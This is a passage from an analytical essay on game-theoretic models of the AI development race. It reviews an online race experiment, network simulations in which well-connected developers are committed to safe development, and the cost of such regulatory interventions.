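All these results assume that teams respond to payoffs, including the risk of disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people recruited online, who played a short version of the race in pairs. The speeds and round payoffs matched those in the example with no detection. Races lasted nine rounds on average and the winner's prize was 100, or about 11 per round, so the prize was important but less dominant than in the early races above. They varied only the greatest possible risk of losing everything after winning or tying, which was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

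Raising this risk from 0.6 to 0.9 did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. In the researchers' own model of the experiment, the increase should have changed the best strategy from starting unsafe to starting safe. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

Among participants who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, and they caution that the links may not be causal.

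The experiment is a reason to be careful with the race model's exact thresholds, especially those for fines, which also work by making unsafe development less profitable. If people mostly react to what their rivals do, commitments may have an advantage that the payoffs don't include, because they give each team some assurance about the other. However, Fernández Domingos and Han did not test any incentives, and companies with billions at stake may calculate more carefully than people playing online for small sums.

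## Safe developers placed at the hubs of the AI race

If AI developers copy whoever earns most, a regulator might only need to make the best-connected ones safe, and the rest could copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this in 2022 by simulating the race between safe and unsafe developers on the networks used in the studies of cooperation and fairness. In early races, a few permanently safe hubs made many other developers safe. The researchers didn't include the cost of making a hub safe, so their results don't show whether the policy would save money.

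### A thousand developers

Cimpeanu and colleagues compared a population of 100 developers who all race each other, a square lattice of 1,024, and scale-free BA and DMS networks of 1,000. Developers have four connections on average in both the lattice and the scale-free networks. Connected developers race each other and can copy each other. Each race has its own prize, and a developer's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a developer with 60 connections competes for 60 prizes at once.

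Every developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Developers take turns comparing their scores with a random neighbour's, and copy that neighbour with a probability set by the Fermi rule with β = 1. In an early race, scores differ by tens or hundreds of points, so developers almost always copy a neighbour who scored higher and almost never one who scored lower. The researchers ran 25 simulations on each of ten networks per type, for 10,000 generations each.

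### Safer without any intervention

On the lattice, the results were almost the same as in the fully connected population. Some safe development appeared near the upper edge of the dilemma zone, where safety is better for the developers as a group but unsafe development spreads. Adding the corner neighbours, which gives each developer eight rivals, made little difference.

Scale-free networks reduced unsafe development in most of the dilemma zone, and DMS networks did so more than BA networks. The reduction was largest when the risk of disaster was high, for example 0.65, and smaller at 0.5. Near the lower end of the zone, these networks didn't help. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that early races on scale-free networks need some regulation, but less than the fully connected model suggests.

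### How a safe hub overtakes an unsafe one

Suppose a safe hub and an unsafe hub race each other, and each also has 20 small neighbours of its own. The race is early and the risk of disaster is 0.5, so the payoffs per round are the same as in the earlier example. Two safe developers get 51 each, and two unsafe ones get about 38 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one gets 1.8 and the unsafe one gets 75.6.

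| | Safe hub's score | Unsafe hub's score |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each hub's small neighbours are safe | about 530 | about 1,210 |
| All small neighbours have copied their own hub | about 1,020 | about 840 |

The unsafe hub is far ahead at first, but as its neighbours also become unsafe, it no longer has slow rivals to beat and its income falls. The safe hub's income almost doubles. When the unsafe hub next compares itself with the safe one, it switches to safe development, and its neighbours follow.

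A hub's neighbours usually change before the other hub does, because a small developer with two connections compares itself with its hub half the time, while a hub with 21 connections rarely compares itself with the other hub. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) describes the same sequence in a prisoner's dilemma. It also shows that a scale-free network in effect turns that dilemma into a coordination game, in which cooperation spreads once enough players cooperate. In one simulation by Szolnoki and colleagues, the last defecting hub kept defecting for about 16,000 steps, and cooperation jumped soon after it switched. The hubs must be connected for this to happen, as high cooperation disappears if the connections between them are removed, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

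The example also suggests why networks don't help at low risk. Once the neighbours have copied their hubs, the safe hub wins only if each hub has at least 6 small neighbours at a risk of 0.5, 18 at 0.4, or 76 at 0.35. The largest hub in a network of 1,000 has about 63 connections by Barabási and Albert's growth formula, fewer than the 76 needed at a risk of 0.35.

Most of the benefit disappears when scores are divided by degree. In the first row of the table, the safe hub would score about 25. A small unsafe neighbour who races this hub and one unsafe developer would score about 57, so it has no reason to copy the hub, but the hub may well copy it. With payoffs normalised this way, Cimpeanu and colleagues found nearly the same results as in populations without hubs, apart from slight improvements in the dilemma zone. In one part of the long race where unsafe development was unwanted, there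 was more of it than on the lattice.

Less extreme normalisation may do less damage. In the prisoner's dilemma, Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperators still held most hubs when payoffs were almost fully normalised. But those hubs changed their behaviour much more often, so they had trouble passing it on.

### The long race works the other way

In a long race, developers live mainly on their current products. Cimpeanu and colleagues used a race of a million steps in which an unsafe developer has a 60 per cent chance of exposure in each round. Their formulas give these payoffs per round:

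| Rival | Safe developer | Unsafe developer, risk 0.1 | Unsafe developer, risk 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Unsafe | 2.04 | 1.16 | 0.90 |

A safe developer earns more than an unsafe one whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so in a fully connected population everyone becomes safe. At a risk of 0.1, developers then earn less than the 1.16 each would earn if all were unsafe.

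Hubs change this because a safe hub's income per neighbour falls from 2.04 to 1.01 as its neighbours copy it, while an unsafe hub's income rises from 0.88 to 1.16 at a risk of 0.1. Unsafe hubs can therefore win, which fits the finding that the best-connected developers tend to be unsafe in long races. At this low risk, unsafe behaviour is good for the developers' earnings, and a regulator has little need to encourage it.

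The same tendency sometimes kept development unsafe where safety would have been better. At a risk of 0.3, an unsafe hub surrounded by unsafe neighbours earns 0.90 per neighbour, while a safe hub surrounded by safe neighbours earns 1.01. An unsafe hub with about 12 per cent more neighbours can therefore earn as much in total as the safe one.

### Making hubs permanently safe

Cimpeanu and colleagues then replaced some developers with committed ones, who always act safely and never copy anyone. They started with the best-connected developer and worked down the ranking to the top 10 per cent, or 100 developers. Other developers could copy the committed ones, unlike the facilitators in the 2014 study.

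| Race and risk | Better for the developers as a group | Effect of committed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Early, 0.5 | safe | Safety rises sharply as the hubs commit, then more slowly, then levels off; stronger on DMS networks |
| Early, 0.1 | unsafe | Unsafe development declines gradually |
| Long, 0.3 | safe | One committed developer at the largest hub usually makes everyone safe |
| Long, 0.1 | unsafe | One committed developer at the largest hub usually makes everyone safe, which lowers earnings |

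In the early race at a risk of 0.5, commitment probably helps most at the start, when a safe hub has a lower score than an unsafe one. An ordinary safe hub that compares scores too soon will switch to unsafe, but a committed hub stays safe long enough for its neighbours to copy it and its score to rise.

Hubs were more effective than other well-connected developers. When Cimpeanu and colleagues committed the same 100 developers in reverse order, starting with the least connected of them, the sharp rise in safety didn't occur. A regulator who could obtain only a few commitments should therefore start with the most connected developers.

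A mistake does less harm in the early race when the risk is 0.1. Two unsafe developers earn about 69 each and two safe ones earn 51 each, so unsafe hubs have little reason to follow a committed hub of similar size. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that a few committed hubs did little damage to innovation in this case.

In the long race, a single committed developer, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make every developer choose safety. The payoffs suggest that unsafe development persists only because hubs and their neighbours support each other, since safety already has the higher payoff in each single race. A committed developer at the largest hub gives safety a permanent base from which to spread. At a risk of 0.1, the developers' payoffs are then about 13 per cent lower than if all had stayed unsafe. Whether this is a real loss depends on harm to outsiders, which the model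 leaves out.

A regulator who doesn't know how long the race will last therefore can't assume that committing a few hubs to safety is harmless. The researchers suggest that developers who adapt to their rivals' behaviour might prevent this loss in long races, but they did not simulate such developers on networks.

### What came from the studies of cost

The race study shares its networks and its copying rule with the studies of cooperation and fairness, and it also selects players by degree. The rest of the intervention is different:

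| | Influence rule in the cost studies | Committed developers in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Central players who already show the desired behaviour | The best-connected developers, safe or unsafe |
| What happens to them | They receive θ and can still switch | They stay safe permanently |
| What the institution spends | θ for every payment | No cost recorded |
| What counts as success | The lowest total cost for a minimum level of the behaviour | Less unsafe development, or more where that is better |

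The committed developers are a stronger intervention than the influence rule, because Cimpeanu and colleagues simply make an unsafe hub safe. The success of these developers in the early race therefore doesn't contradict the disappointing results of paying hubs on BA networks.

The race study contains no budget, no payment that stops at a threshold, and no comparison with paying every safe developer or paying by neighbourhood. Converting a hub could be very expensive, so committing only a few developers may not save money. In the early race at a risk of 0.5, a developer that becomes safe gives up about 36 per round for each unsafe rival and about 25 for each safe one. If all their rivals were unsafe, a developer with 60 connections would lose about 2,200 per round, and one with 2 would lose about 73.

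If the institution had to compensate developers for these losses, the cost would depend on the number of connections, not the number of developers. By the growth formula, the best-connected 1 per cent of developers in a BA network have about 8 per cent of the connections, and the best-connected 10 per cent have about 30 per cent, counting each connection once for each of the two developers it joins. At the same price per connection, committing the top 10 per cent would cost about 30 per cent as much as committing everyone. That could still be a good bargain, but the saving is much smaller than it would be if the institution paid the same amount per developer. A legal requirement could cost the institution less because the hubs would bear the loss themselves.

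### Extra speed and extra money

In a supplementary test on DMS networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues gave committed hubs extra support. One version simulated faster development by adding 2B/W to a committed hub's score, which is 200 per round in an early race. The other added 10 million, so that anyone who compared themselves with the hub would copy it. For comparison, the prize is 10,000, and an unsafe hub with 63 safe neighbours earns less than 5,000 per round at a risk of 0.5.

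Both versions improved safety only slightly. Extra money worked better when the risk of disaster was low, and extra speed worked better when the risk was high. The researchers conclude that targeting a very small minority can't entirely remove the tensions of the race.

Paying a hub probably adds little because its small neighbours already copy it, and developers farther away never compare themselves with it. Payments to hubs had the same problem in the fairness study. In the AI race, a small developer that copies the funded hub and also races two unsafe developers earns about 55, while an unsafe rival that races the small developer and one other unsafe developer earns about 114. The small developer will become unsafe again if it compares itself with that rival.

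It is unclear how many developers received this support. The supplement describes them as 10 per cent of the high-degree developers, which may not mean the top 10 per cent of all developers. The study defines a hub as a developer with at least a third of the largest degree, and a network of 1,000 has only about 10 to 15 hubs, so a tenth of them would be one or two developers. In that case, the test shows that generous funding can't make up for having too few committed hubs, but it provides little evidence about the effect of funding the top 100 developers. An experiment that accounts for cost would need to vary both the amount of funding and the number of recipients.

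In the published article, Cimpeanu and colleagues make stronger claims than these results support. They write that enforcing safety among a select minority can ease the tensions of the race "in nearly all cases", and that safety can emerge without sacrificing innovation. Their long race at a risk of 0.1 is a clear exception, and a regulator would still need to act at low risks within the dilemma zone.

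They also write that slowing key developers in early races can dramatically reduce existential risk. But in the model, only the unsafe developer loses its gains in a disaster, and the share of unsafe developers is a poor measure of the danger to everybody else. If 50 of the 1,000 developers remained unsafe and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, at least one disaster would be practically certain. For catastrophic risks, it matters most to make the last few per cent of developers safe, which is where paying hubs became so expensive in the fairness study.

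### Companies are not a thousand-node network

Cimpeanu and colleagues give several reasons for modelling developers on unequal networks. Earlier research found that some firms have far more collaborators than others, and some scientists have far more co-authors. Developers form alliances and interact more within their groups than outside them. Many companies compete in several markets while others compete in only a few, and a company's position among its partners influences how it shares resources and innovates. The researchers acknowledge they can't be sure what the real network of AI developers looks like.

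These are good reasons to expect inequality, but collaboration isn't the same as racing. In the model, every connection brings another separate prize, which suits a company that sells many products in different markets. A company with 60 rivals for one leading position can win it only once, so its income doesn't grow with its number of rivals in the same way. It is closer to a hub with normalised payoffs, where the advantage of safe hubs nearly vanished.

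The leading companies may also be too few and too closely connected for safe behavior to spread among them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. If five such companies all compete with each other in the early race at a risk of 0.5, a single company committed to safety earns about 7 per round and each of the other four earns about 190, so nobody copies it. Even if four are committed, they earn 155 each, while the remaining unsafe company earns 302.

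The simulations match this example. In the fully connected population of 100, making 10 per cent of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the others. Density is a problem on scale-free networks too. Pacheco and colleagues found that cooperation in the standard version of their game could hardly survive once players averaged more than about ten connections. The average in the race study was four.

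The model has more support if the industry is taken to include more than the frontier companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the number of actors in AI development is large and growing, and counts universities, nations and open-source communities as well as companies. Frontier companies could then be hubs whose practices many smaller developers copy. Commitments by the frontier companies might spread good practice to these developers even without slowing competition among the frontier companies themselves.

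### Who would agree to be the safe hub

In the simulations, a committed developer keeps its connections however badly it does, but a real company could lose them. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a company that pauses alone could waste years of work and drop out of the leading group without making anyone safer. In the model's terms, it might stop being a hub because it became safe. The essay also cites an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that stretch years ahead. A company with such obligations would presumably want a great deal of money to slow down permanently.

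*Who Can Say No?* also describes a less demanding first step, in which a laboratory discloses how it governs itself but doesn't commit to slow development. Disclosure may be easier to obtain, but it is much less than the fixed safe behaviour in the simulations.

Rivals might respond to a committed company without copying it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a few laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. If one laboratory slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals also slow, but only part of the way to that pace. A commitment therefore has some influence even among a few strategic companies, though far less than one committed hub has in the long race on a network.

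People in the race experiment also reacted to what their rivals had just done, and Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with such strategies. At the highest risk they tested, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then respond to the rival's behaviour, while at low risk it was to be unsafe always. So a committed developer might keep responsive rivals safe when the risk is high, but can't count on doing so when the risk is low.

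### No model with a price

As of December 2026, no published model seems to combine an AI race, a network with hubs and a cost for influencing those hubs. In the 2022 overview, Han discussed races on networks and cost-efficient payments separately, and listed the combined effects of incentives, commitments and complex networks as a question for future research. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies different gaps, such as how users' trust influences developers.

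Recent models address some parts of this problem. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) calculates the cost of incentives for cooperation, but in well-mixed populations. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) studies how regulators and media investigations can encourage developers to build safe systems, but it doesn't target developers by their position in a network.

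*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) comes closer to addressing whom to target, because it distinguishes the company that builds a general-purpose model from the specialists who adapt it. A regulator can set minimum safety levels for them, but these are legal requirements, so the paper doesn't show how much an institution would have to pay either group.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies one provider that supplies a model to several competing firms. The provider is a hub, but unlike the hubs in the race study, it doesn't depend on imitation for its influence. The provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, while a firm's own training benefits only that firm. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees don't fully reflect what its safety work is worth to others.

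That is an argument for directing support to the provider, and a regulator could estimate the amount from the missing revenue. It is also a reason to be careful with strict minimum standards, which raise safety investment but may reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market. But Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic output or bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't be used to estimate the missing price for a safe hub in a race to powerful AI.
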